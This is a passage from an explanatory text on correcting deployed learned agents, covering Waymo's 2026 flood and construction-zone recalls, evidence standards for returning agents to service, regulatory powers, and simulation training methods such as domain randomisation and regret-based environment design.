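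*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a wider range of options for developers of the most capable AI models, drawing on incident response in cybersecurity. Short of shutting a model down, a developer can block certain users, limit how often people use it, switch off particular capabilities or prohibit particular uses. For example, the developer of a coding agent could cut off its internet access but still let it edit files.

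The framework that O'Brien and colleagues propose covers preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery, and much of the work comes before any incident. They recommend that developers keep control over access to their models, set up teams to plan corrections, and agree with business customers that such corrections are allowed. Without that agreement, a company that has built a product on the model could lose its service overnight with no plan for replacing it. The framework does not cover models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether developers who follow the framework do less harm.

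### Waymo's floods and construction zones

Waymo has the control over access that the framework calls for, because it owns all its driverless taxis and can change their software and permitted routes remotely. It used this control repeatedly in 2026, so its record is one of the most detailed public examples of a developer restricting an agent and then returning it to service.

It is unclear how much of the cars' behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues, including Waymo researchers, trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving data. Adding reinforcement learning to imitation of human drivers cut failures in the hardest simulated scenarios by over 38%, but that policy is not necessarily the one in the cars. Waymo's overview *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also includes reinforcement learning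 in simulation in the training process, but does not establish how much of the deployed driving it accounts for. Waymo's 2026 recall filings do not attribute the failures to a policy trained this way or establish that the situations were absent from training. The case is therefore evidence about learned driving systems in general.

On 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away. A detector of the kind described in the previous section would have added little, because the car had already noticed the hazard and responded wrongly.

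On the same day, Waymo barred its cars from places and times with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The restriction was an interim remedy, and Waymo was still developing the final one when it filed the recall. The restriction had the advantage of relying on weather forecasts, which do not depend on the car's judgement of standing water. But it did not keep the cars out of all floods. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

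Waymo's cars had a separate problem on freeways, where the company had begun carrying passengers in several cities in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also based on Waymo's account, lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. The filing does not specify where this restriction applied or when it ended. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes where construction was under way.

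The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until Waymo could identify and address the root causes. In its report to NHTSA, Waymo attributed the events to software that put too much weight on avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The car needs different priorities if it recognised the zone and swerved in anyway to avoid something else, but better perception if it did not recognise the zone. Outsiders cannot tell from Waymo's wording how much each fault contributed.

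On 8 June, the Safety Board decided to recall the 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel. Waymo installed new software between 16 and 29 June. The update addressed both stated causes by improving the recognition of construction zones and giving them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo added better information about planned closures and gave remote staff more scope to help a car that had entered one.

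Waymo first resumed freeway operations on 25 June, according to the filing, though press accounts usually date the return to July. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow, after what the company described as software upgrades, simulation and testing.

The cars were soon entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, from the later recall documents, eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to Waymo, none involved a collision or an injury. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic,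 and officers had to block its path.

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in California. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of their repeated incursions into construction zones. Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in all its other markets the same day, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Neither step became widely known until 17 November. Service on ordinary streets continued.

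Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo kept the cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent remedy. The other concerned junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal but the officer was then briefly hidden from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had already completed a software update for this second problem on 6 November.

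The June update may have helped despite the autumn incidents, perhaps by preventing most incursions of the kind seen in May but not other kinds. Waymo's freeway service had also expanded to Austin in September, and nobody outside the company can compare the failure rates without knowing how many construction zones the cars met before and after the update. But whatever evidence persuaded Waymo to return in the summer did not show that its cars would enter closed lanes at least 11 times in six weeks.

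Waymo also responded faster in May, when it restricted freeway driving one day after the incursions. In November, its cars remained on the freeways for six days after the Burlingame incident, and three of the 11 incidents happened in that time.

### Is withdrawal the safe default?

The argument for taking an agent out of service after a failure, and asking questions later, rests on four premises:

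1. The agent will probably fail again if it stays in service unchanged.
2. Developers can withdraw it without creating a new danger.
3. Further failures would do more harm than the agent's absence.
4. A pause is reversible and an injury may not be, so developers who are in doubt should pause.

Developers have good reason to expect a frozen policy to fail again, because the failure doesn't change the policy and every copy has the same weakness. Waymo's cars entered construction zones 13 times between 11 April and 18 May. A single failure is much weaker evidence of how often the problem will recur. Developers can only find that out by investigating, and an agent left in service could fail again while they do so.

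Withdrawal is also safer than an emergency stop in most cases. A developer can let cars finish their trips and assign no new ones, so the cars don't block junctions as some did during the San Francisco power cut. Taking cars off freeways is easier still, because they can use other roads. An agent that runs something continuously, such as a building's cooling, has to hand over to another controller before it goes out of service.

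It is much harder to establish whether the agent's absence does less harm. People who can't take a driverless taxi may drive themselves or ride with a human driver, and human drivers also crash. In June, Waymo claimed that its cars had 92% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers would, according to Engadget. By November, it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, as Potter (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo has a commercial interest in these comparisons, but some independent evidence also points to fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76% below that of human drivers, but warned that such comparisons are difficult because humans and companies report crashes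 differently.

These figures are not enough to answer the question for freeways. Waymo opened freeway service to the public only in late 2025, so most of the miles in its averages presumably come from ordinary streets. An agent can also have a low average failure rate but fail often in a rare situation, as the warehouse robot did on wet floors.

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars travels 10 million freeway miles a year, and that human drivers would have 10 injury crashes over that distance while the driverless cars would have 2, plus any caused by a newly discovered fault around construction zones. If human drivers take over all these trips, withdrawing the fleet reduces injury crashes only if the fault would cause more than 8 a year.

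Suppose construction zones account for 2% of the miles, and the fleet can avoid only those. Human drivers would take over just 200,000 miles, and the restriction would be worthwhile if the fault caused more than 0.16 crashes a year. This is a fiftieth of the earlier threshold, so a precise restriction is much easier to justify than full withdrawal. But the fleet needs a reliable way to find the construction zones. Planned closures can go on a map, but the map may not show cones that a crew moved overnight. If the car can't recognise those cones itself, the developers may have to keep the fleet off all freeways to avoid a small part of them.

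The calculation overstates the harm from withdrawal if passengers switch to something safer than a human driver. Waymo still offered trips on ordinary streets, so some freeway passengers probably took a longer ride in the same kind of car. The calculation also counts crashes without regard to who gets hurt. Road workers, unlike passengers, did not choose to be near a driverless car.

The argument that a pause can be reversed is weak for the same reason. If a pause leads to more crashes because people are driving instead, those injuries are as permanent as any the agent would cause, and harder to trace to the decision. Reversibility does support a short pause when developers have no idea how serious a fault is, because a few days of trips with human drivers carry a small, fairly predictable risk, while the fault may carry a large one. The longer the pause lasts, the more its defenders need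 to estimate both risks.

### How much evidence a return needs

Before returning an agent to service, a developer needs evidence that the new version can handle the situation in which the old one failed, because installing an update doesn't show that the problem is fixed. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing, and it then filed a recall. The Austin school district counted at least five more violations after the claimed fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, following numerous incidents, most of them after Waymo reported deploying it.

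The natural evidence is a run of successful trials, and statistics gives a simple rule for how far to trust one. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper bound with 95% confidence, developers look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small

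If a warehouse robot completes 300 wet-floor trips without a failure, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such trips. A robot that failed on 1% or more would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 300. Developers can estimate this 1% limit by dividing 3 by the number of trips. They use 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0.

A failure rate below 1% would be a large improvement on the warehouse robot's earlier 20%, but it would not show that wet floors had become as safe as dry ones, where the robot fails on 0.1% of trips. Showing that would take about 3,000 wet trips without a failure, which at 50 a day means 60 days of testing instead of six. If the robot fails once during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the developers need roughly 475 trips to support the same 1% claim.

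For very rare harms, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Developers therefore look at more frequent events, such as minor crashes or entries into closed lanes, and have to argue that these predict serious harms.

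Trials are often less independent than the formula assumes. Driving past one well-marked construction site 300 times provides much less information than driving past 300 sites with different cones, signs, lighting and traffic. The trials must also resemble what the agent will meet after its return, which is hard to arrange when the developers had not anticipated the cause of the original failure.

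Testing many versions of a policy also weakens the evidence from a clean run. Suppose developers try ten versions, each of which still fails on 1% of trips over wet floors, and release the first to complete 300 such trips without a failure. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Developers can guard against this by deciding in advance how many trials they will run and what counts as a failure, and by testing the chosen version again on new cases.

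Passing such a test may not be enough for a large fleet. If a car wrongly enters one construction zone in 10,000, it has a 97% chance of handling 300 of them without error. A fleet that encounters 1,000 zones a day would wrongly enter one about every ten days. Waymo's June filing lists incursions but not the number of zones its cars handled correctly, so readers can't use it to calculate a failure rate or judge how many trials would have been adequate.

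Withdrawal makes this evidence harder to collect, because an agent kept off wet floors completes no trips on them. Developers can test the agent in a simulator, though the sim-to-real gap limits what the results show. They can also test in the real world with a person ready to take over, as Waymo planned to do on freeways after the November ban. Someone then has to judge whether each takeover prevented a failure or was unnecessary. Counting every takeover as a failure is the cautious choice, but it makes the agent look worse than it is if the supervisor intervenes too readily.

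Returning the agent to service in stages gives developers more evidence of how it performs and limits the harm if earlier tests missed a problem. Waymo reopened its freeway service in one city before the others. For this to work as a test, each stage must last long enough for the agent to encounter the difficult situation many times, and developers should decide beforehand which events will return it to the previous stage. They also need to test a new version in situations the old one handled well, because retraining can damage existing abilities.

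### Who decides

Until 11 November, Waymo made most of these decisions itself. Its committee imposed the freeway restrictions in April and May, and the company chose when to return. A developer has the detailed logs and can act within hours, as Waymo did after the flood. But it loses revenue while the agent is out of service, so it has a reason to accept weak evidence that the agent is ready to return.

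In the United States, a software recall commits the manufacturer to a remedy but does not in itself take any vehicle off the road, so it leaves the developer more freedom to decide when to withdraw an agent than the word "recall" suggests. Under 49 U.S.C. 30118, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify NHTSA and the owners, even if it has already fixed the fault. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in 2025 over low-speed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, months after it had updated all of them.

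If NHTSA finds a safety defect that the manufacturer disputes, it can order a recall after hearing the manufacturer's arguments. It can also check afterwards whether a remedy was adequate, as it is doing with the school buses. When NHTSA acknowledged the flood recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), it told Waymo to amend its report with a description of the final remedy, and set a schedule of eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones. These reports create a public record, but NHTSA left the decision to resume with Waymo.

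California's DMV has more direct control because driverless cars need its permits. In 2023 it suspended Cruise's permits, which stopped the company's driverless cars throughout the state. The DMV adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that let it impose narrower restrictions on a driverless fleet for public safety, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The freeway ban is one such restriction and has no end date. Waymo must show that its corrective actions work, and the DMV will decide whether the cars can return to freeways.

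This shifts the burden of proof to the company, but the standard remains vague. According to CBS News, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The published conditions don't specify a maximum failure rate or number of trials. A numerical standard would be easier to check, but Waymo could then focus on the kinds of construction zone in the test. An open-ended standard lets the DMV ask for more evidence when it notices a gap, but it also makes the DMV's decision hard to predict or challenge.

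The European Union's AI Act also divides responsibility between providers and national authorities for the systems it classes as high-risk, once the relevant provisions apply. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Under Article 79, national authorities that find a breach can require the same kinds of action and set a deadline. In the Act, withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching the market, and recalling it means getting it back from those who already have it or disabling its use. An EU recall can therefore take an agent out of service, which an American software recall does not do.

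These duties would not directly apply to a case like Waymo's in Europe, because the Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to separate vehicle legislation. They would cover some other learned systems, such as those used as safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o. OpenAI's rollback was voluntary and took about a day once it had begun, and an outside regulator would have struggled to gather evidence that quickly.

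## Training on a wider range of simulated environments

To teach an agent to cross wet floors rather than avoid them, developers have to retrain it, usually in a simulator, on a set of floors that includes wet ones, and then release the new version.

The simplest method is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings at random during training. At the start of an episode, the simulator might draw new values for the floor's friction, the parcel's weight and the strength of the motors. *p* is the distribution it draws from, and *c* is one set of values. As *Physical AI* (2026) sets out, developers then look for the policy π with the highest expected return over that distribution:

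max over π of E[*R*(π, *c*)], with *c* drawn from *p*

Ordinary training is also meant to raise this average, but here the developers choose *p* deliberately, and the method's success depends largely on that choice.

### What the range does to the wet-floor robot

Suppose the warehouse robot must stop within half a metre if someone steps into the aisle. Its braking distance is *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is its speed, *μ* is the friction coefficient (a measure of grip) and *g* is gravity, roughly 10 m/s². The fastest safe speed is therefore √(10*μ) metres per second. This is 2.4 m/s on a dry floor with *μ* = 0.6 and 1.7 m/s on a wet floor with *μ* = 0.3.

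Suppose also that the robot can't tell floors apart and has no memory, so it has to learn one speed for all of them. If collisions carry a heavy penalty, it will learn the fastest speed that is safe on the slipperiest simulated floor. The table shows the result for four ranges.

| Friction in simulation | Speed learned | Braking distance on the wet floor | Speed as a share of the safe dry-floor speed |
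|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.0 m/s | 0.67 m | 82% |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 1.7 m/s | 0.50 m | 71% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 1.4 m/s | 0.33 m | 58% |
| 0.05 to 0.8 | 0.7 m/s | 0.08 m | 29% |

When trained on the first range, the robot overshoots by 17 centimetres on the real wet floor, which lies outside that range. The wet floor is well inside the third range, and the robot stops in time when trained on it.

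The second range puts the wet floor exactly at the edge, so the trained robot may still fail to stop on it. Training maximises average reward, and a robot that drives at 1.8 m/s fails to stop only on the slipperiest 5% of simulated floors, which include the wet floor's conditions. If the collision penalty is modest, the time saved on the other 95% can outweigh those failures. *Physical AI* warns of a similar problem with lopsided distributions: even a wide range that contains the true value is of little use if the distribution gives almost no probability to values near it.

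The last range includes floors as slippery as wet ice. The robot is safe on all of them, but it moves through dry aisles at less than a third of the speed it could manage, as a precaution against ice it may never encounter.

Real policies show the same trade-off. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a walking policy. The typical error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. The choice of ranges made little difference to sideways movement or turning, so a range that is too wide for one part of a task can be harmless for another.

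Even mild variation in training can help if the test conditions stay within the same range. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone had to balance a pendulum. One policy trained with fixed settings, and another trained while the drone's mass, inertia and motor response times varied by up to 10% either way. Over 1,000 test episodes with the same kind of variation, the policy trained with variation averaged a reward of 643, compared with 440 for the fixed-settings policy. It had scored slightly lower during training, 398 against 428, so a developer who looked only at training scores would have chosen the policy that did worse in testing.

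Giving the agent memory can reduce the drawbacks of training on a wide range of environments. A robot that brakes gently at the start of each trip and remembers how far it slid can drive fast on dry floors and slowly on wet ones. But the policy then has to learn to identify the type of floor, which is harder than learning one speed.

### Choosing the range by hand or automatically

Developers often choose the ranges of simulation settings by hand. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the robot's important properties as accurately as practical for precise tasks, then randomising what remains uncertain. It also warns against implausible combinations of settings, because the policy may learn the wrong behaviour from them.

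Random sampling can produce unrealistic combinations of simulator settings. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a standard routine that draws two friction values independently, one for surfaces at rest and one for surfaces sliding over each other. Sliding friction can't exceed friction at rest, so when the sliding value comes out higher, the routine lowers it to the resting value. If both values come from the same range, they end up equal on about half of the simulated floors. The bicycle's developers fixed this by drawing the sliding value first and then a higher resting value. They also found that randomising the motor controllers' settings brought no clear benefit on the real bicycle.

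Developers who have recordings of the real system can fit the distribution of simulated environments to them. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to do so. The known upper bound on the sim-to-real gap under uniform randomisation grows in proportion to *N*³ log *N*, where *N* is the number of candidate simulators, so doubling *N* makes the bound more than eight times as large. The actual gap may be far below the bound. A fitted distribution may also leave out conditions that nobody recorded, such as a wet floor, which makes it less useful for preparing an agent for unfamiliar situations.

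In 2019, OpenAI automated the choice of ranges for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes how training began in a single simulated environment calibrated to the real hand. Each setting had a lower and an upper limit, which both started at the calibrated value. The algorithm then repeated these steps alongside ordinary training:

1. Fix one setting at one of its limits and draw the others from their current ranges.
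2. Run the policy and record how well it does.
3. After enough runs at that limit, average the results. Widen the range if the average is above an upper threshold, and narrow it if the average is below a lower one.

The researchers first tested this on a simpler task, in which the hand had to turn a block through up to 50 target orientations in a row. A policy trained with hand-picked ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 across ten trials on the real hand. A policy trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. The two policies performed almost equally well in simulation, so those results were a poor guide to performance in the real world.

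The comparison is somewhat unfair to hand-picked ranges, because the researchers reused ranges from an earlier project without retuning them for the changed hand and simulator. In that project, a policy trained with carefully tuned ranges averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that automation saves months of tuning than that it works better than careful tuning. A policy trained with automatic ranges did reach 32.0 successes, but it trained for much longer and with more computing power.

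For the Rubik's cube, the researchers supplied the sequence of moves, and reinforcement learning trained only the policy that moved the fingers. The best policy completed a difficult sequence of 43 rotations and flips in two of ten trials, using a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When a separately trained vision network estimated those angles instead, the hand never completed the sequence. By then, the project's policies had accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

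The researchers tested whether this policy used its memory. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took about 4 seconds each. When they changed the simulated physics partway through, flips slowed and then sped up, even though the policy's weights were frozen. The policy was apparently inferring how its current hand and cube behaved, like the robot that uses gentle test braking.

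Widening the ranges gradually also makes training easier. When OpenAI trained new policies on fixed ranges, those with the widest ranges took longest to learn. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large variation can make training fail. The developers therefore waited for the policy's success rate to rise before introducing variation, then increased it in steps.

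### How many environments an agent needs

Some differences between situations are hard to describe with a few adjustable settings. A warehouse's layout, for instance, includes the position of every shelf. Developers can write a program that builds a complete new layout from a random number, a technique called procedural generation. The program can produce as many environments as they have the computing power to train on.

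In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured how many training levels an agent needs to handle unseen ones. They created CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs from left to right past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. Agents trained on 100 levels solved 99% of those levels but only 67% of unseen ones. Agents solved 85% of unseen levels after training on 1,000 levels, 96% after 4,000 and 98% after 16,000. With 16,000 training levels, they did equally well on old and new levels.

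These figures are for the better of two network designs. With the smaller network, agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 88% of unseen levels and only 89% of the training levels, so more levels could hardly have helped much. The number of levels needed also depends on the task. In a maze game that required memory, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 68% of new ones, and it took about 128,000 mazes to reach 99%.

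Later experiments showed the same pattern in a wider set of games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a collection of 16 procedurally generated games including CoinRun. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on unseen levels as on familiar ones. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain point also improved scores on the training levels, perhaps because agents learned skills on easy levels that helped with harder ones.

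The same researchers trained agents on levels in a fixed order, with each agent moving to the next level only after solving the last. The agents learned to complete the first several levels of most games, which looked like progress, but tests with the levels shuffled showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

These results support training on thousands of environments instead of dozens. But the unseen levels in the main experiments came from the same generator as the training levels, so they were new but not out of distribution. An agent trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels is ready for another level from that generator, but CoinRun also provides clear evidence that it can't handle levels the generator would never produce.

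### The variety that teaches the right goal

In the game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. As described earlier, an agent trained this way runs past the coin when it is elsewhere. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study named after the game, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent picked up the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, so it was mostly bumping into the coin on its way right. Even after 100,000 levels, it had not learned to look for the coin, because running right had worked in all of them.

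To test how much variety was needed, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels with a randomly placed coin. Placing it randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents far less likely to miss the coin and reach the end of the level, and larger shares reduced these failures further.

Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within only the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent also learned to find coins in the other 80%. But a small amount of variety is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always placed within a region at the top right of a maze. Agents did better on fully random mazes as this region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

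In CoinRun, the researchers knew which mistaken goal the agent had learned, so they could vary the coin's position to address it. Developers who don't yet know what mistake an agent will make need a way to find the levels that reveal it.

### Choosing environments by regret

Under random sampling, the agent does much of its training on levels it already handles well. In unsupervised environment design, the training system instead chooses levels based on the agent's performance. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats domain randomisation as the special case in which the system rates all levels equally and so picks them at random.

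A common criterion is regret, the gap between the best return anyone could get on a level and the return the agent gets:

Regret(π, *c*) = *R*(π*, *c*) − *R*(π, *c*)

Here *c* is the level, π is the agent's policy and π* is the best possible policy for that level. The warehouse robot earns −0.2 on average on a wet trip. If a more careful policy could earn 0.9, the robot's regret is 1.1. On a floor so icy that every policy crashes almost every time, the robot's return is near −5 but its regret is near zero. Choosing the level with the highest regret therefore sends the robot onto the wet floor, while choosing the one with the lowest return would keep sending it onto the ice, where it can't learn anything useful.

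Ideally, the system always picks the level with the highest regret and the agent learns to make that highest regret as small as possible. This is a game between the two:

min over π of [ max over *c* of Regret(π, *c*) ]

If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the agent must be able to solve every solvable level (restated in Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*). This guarantee requires suitable rewards. For example, failing a level must never earn more than solving one.

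*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a similar result about goals. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and only 0.1% of training levels distinguish the intended goal from a mistaken one. An agent that pursues the mistaken goal perfectly loses at most 0.001 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average return may well produce this agent.

Minimising the highest regret prevents this problem. If the agent can see the whole level, an ideal policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within 0.01 of that ideal has a regret of at most 0.01 on every level, including rare ones, and therefore on any mixture of levels it meets after deployment. The bound is looser if the agent sees only part of the level.

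The guarantee covers only the set of levels that the developers defined, and the reward has to be correct on all of them. The greater practical problem is that developers usually don't know the best possible return, so they have to estimate regret. One method, PAIRED, trains a second agent and estimates regret as the second agent's return minus the first's. Other methods compare the agent's current return with its best past return on the same level, or measure how much better it does than its critic predicted.

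Mead and colleagues point out that these last two estimates tend to miss the hardest levels, because they give high scores only if the agent has sometimes done well. In their example, a few randomly generated mazes have a locked door between the agent and its goal. An agent that hasn't learned to fetch the key never does well in these mazes, so they score low and the system rarely selects them. Their own estimate is based on moments when the agent does worse than expected. They report that it improved on earlier estimates in all the methods they tried. But it can give high scores to impossible levels, so they set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This means that solvable levels that are still too hard for the agent also score zero.

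Some methods use learnability instead of estimating regret. If an agent solves a level with probability *p*, the level's learnability is *p*(1 − *p*). It peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, falls to about 0.05 at a 95% success rate, and is zero for levels that the agent always or never solves.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested whether imperfect estimates are good enough, using the maze games mentioned earlier, in which a simulated mouse had to find cheese or open chests. The share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from a mistaken one ranged from 0.001% to 10%. Agents trained with domain randomisation learned the wrong goal in two of the three games unless this share was around 10%. In the third game, 1% was enough to prevent this.

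Regret-based methods usually worked with much smaller shares. One of them, ACCEL, stores levels on which the agent has high regret and changes them slightly to create more. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best return for each level, agents trained with it avoided the wrong goal in all three games at every share tested, even 0.001%. The researchers could calculate that return because the mazes were simple. With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in the game with keys and chests. Agents rarely achieved a high return by chance in that game, so the estimates were misleading.

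Results on simulated robots are less favourable to the more elaborate methods. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) compared 14 ways of choosing terrain for five four-legged robots, using 350 training runs. Eight settings controlled slopes, stairs, bumps, trenches and blocks. The policies received no picture of the terrain, so the robots had to walk by feel.

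For each robot and set of test levels, the researchers identified a top group, made up of the best method and any others not significantly worse. Uniform randomisation over the full range was never in a top group. PAIRED was in one only for the robot Spot, where all the methods performed similarly on mild random terrain. A simple scheme that legged-robot developers already use appeared most often, in 13 of the 20 top groups. It makes the terrain harder when at least half of the simulated robots succeed and easier when they fall well short of the distance they should have walked. ACCEL was in 11 top groups.

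The Go1 robot succeeded on 62% of mild random terrain and 46% of terrain types absent from training when trained with the simple scheme, compared with 35% and 30% with uniform randomisation. Some of the difference comes from the easy start. A control trained only on very mild terrain also reached 62% on the mild random terrain, but only 39% on the new terrain types. The full range was too hard for most of these robots, so uniform randomisation probably spent much of its training time on terrain where they fell over whatever they did. The researchers gave every method the same number of simulated steps, so uniform randomisation might do better with more training.

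Robots trained on easy terrain could therefore handle more easy terrain, but they needed harder training to handle unfamiliar terrain. Even the best method for each robot succeeded on only 23% to 59% of the new terrain types. The benchmark ran entirely in simulation, and some of those types were severe, so the figures don't predict how often a real robot would fall. They do suggest that choosing better training levels leaves much of the problem unsolved.

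### Three limits on widening the range

Developers must first identify which simulation settings need to vary. OpenAI's algorithm could widen the range of any setting on its list, but it could not add new settings. If developers don't vary floor friction, for example, a robot trained on many warehouse layouts can still skid on a wet floor.

Some variables also matter more than others. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) randomised five features of a tabletop scene for models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Varying the camera's position and the table's height improved real-world success more than varying the background, lighting or clutter. Models of this kind often learn from demonstrations, so the result is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, but it suggests that designers who randomise whatever is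 easiest to change, such as colours, may leave out the variables that matter more.

A search can find some training situations that developers did not think to include. In one of the mouse experiments, none of the original training levels separated the two goals, but ACCEL still prevented goal misgeneralisation when its changes could create levels that did. Researchers have similarly used adversaries to find unforeseen weaknesses in Go programs. However, a search can only find situations it is able to generate, so ACCEL could not expose the problem unless its changes could separate the two goals.

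The second limit is that the simulator has to reproduce whatever makes the situation difficult. A simulator might represent a wet floor as an ordinary floor with less grip. On a real wet floor, a film of water may lift the wheels at higher speeds, so grip falls as the robot speeds up. No single friction value reproduces this effect. Training with a wider range of values doesn't reproduce it either, though it may teach the robot to move slowly enough to avoid the problem.

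The simulation doesn't have to be exact, however. OpenAI's researchers could not model the Rubik's cube accurately and calibrated their model only roughly, but the policy still transferred to the real hand. Randomisation made an even clearer difference to their vision network, which they trained on simulated images by supervised learning. Without randomisation, its estimates of the cube's orientation were off by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. Randomisation raised the error in simulation to 6.5 degrees but cut the error on real images to 7.8 degrees. So random variation can make up for many small inaccuracies in a simulator, although it can't supply a physical effect that the simulator leaves out.

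More training doesn't help if the agent can't tell two situations apart, as with the wet and dry floors that look identical to the robot's sensors. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driving agent whose inputs make an ambulance look the same as a large white car, although it should pull over only for the ambulance.

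Adding ambulances to the simulator only changes which mistake the agent makes. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for failing to give way to an ambulance and 1 point for pulling over needlessly. If one in 1,000 large white vehicles is an ambulance, the agent loses 0.1 points on average by driving on and about 1 by pulling over, so it learns to ignore them all. If developers raise the share to one in ten, it loses 10 points by driving on and 0.9 by pulling over, so it learns to pull over for every large white vehicle. The agent may be confident in either case, because white vehicles are familiar to it. A monitor for unfamiliar observations would then not raise an alarm.

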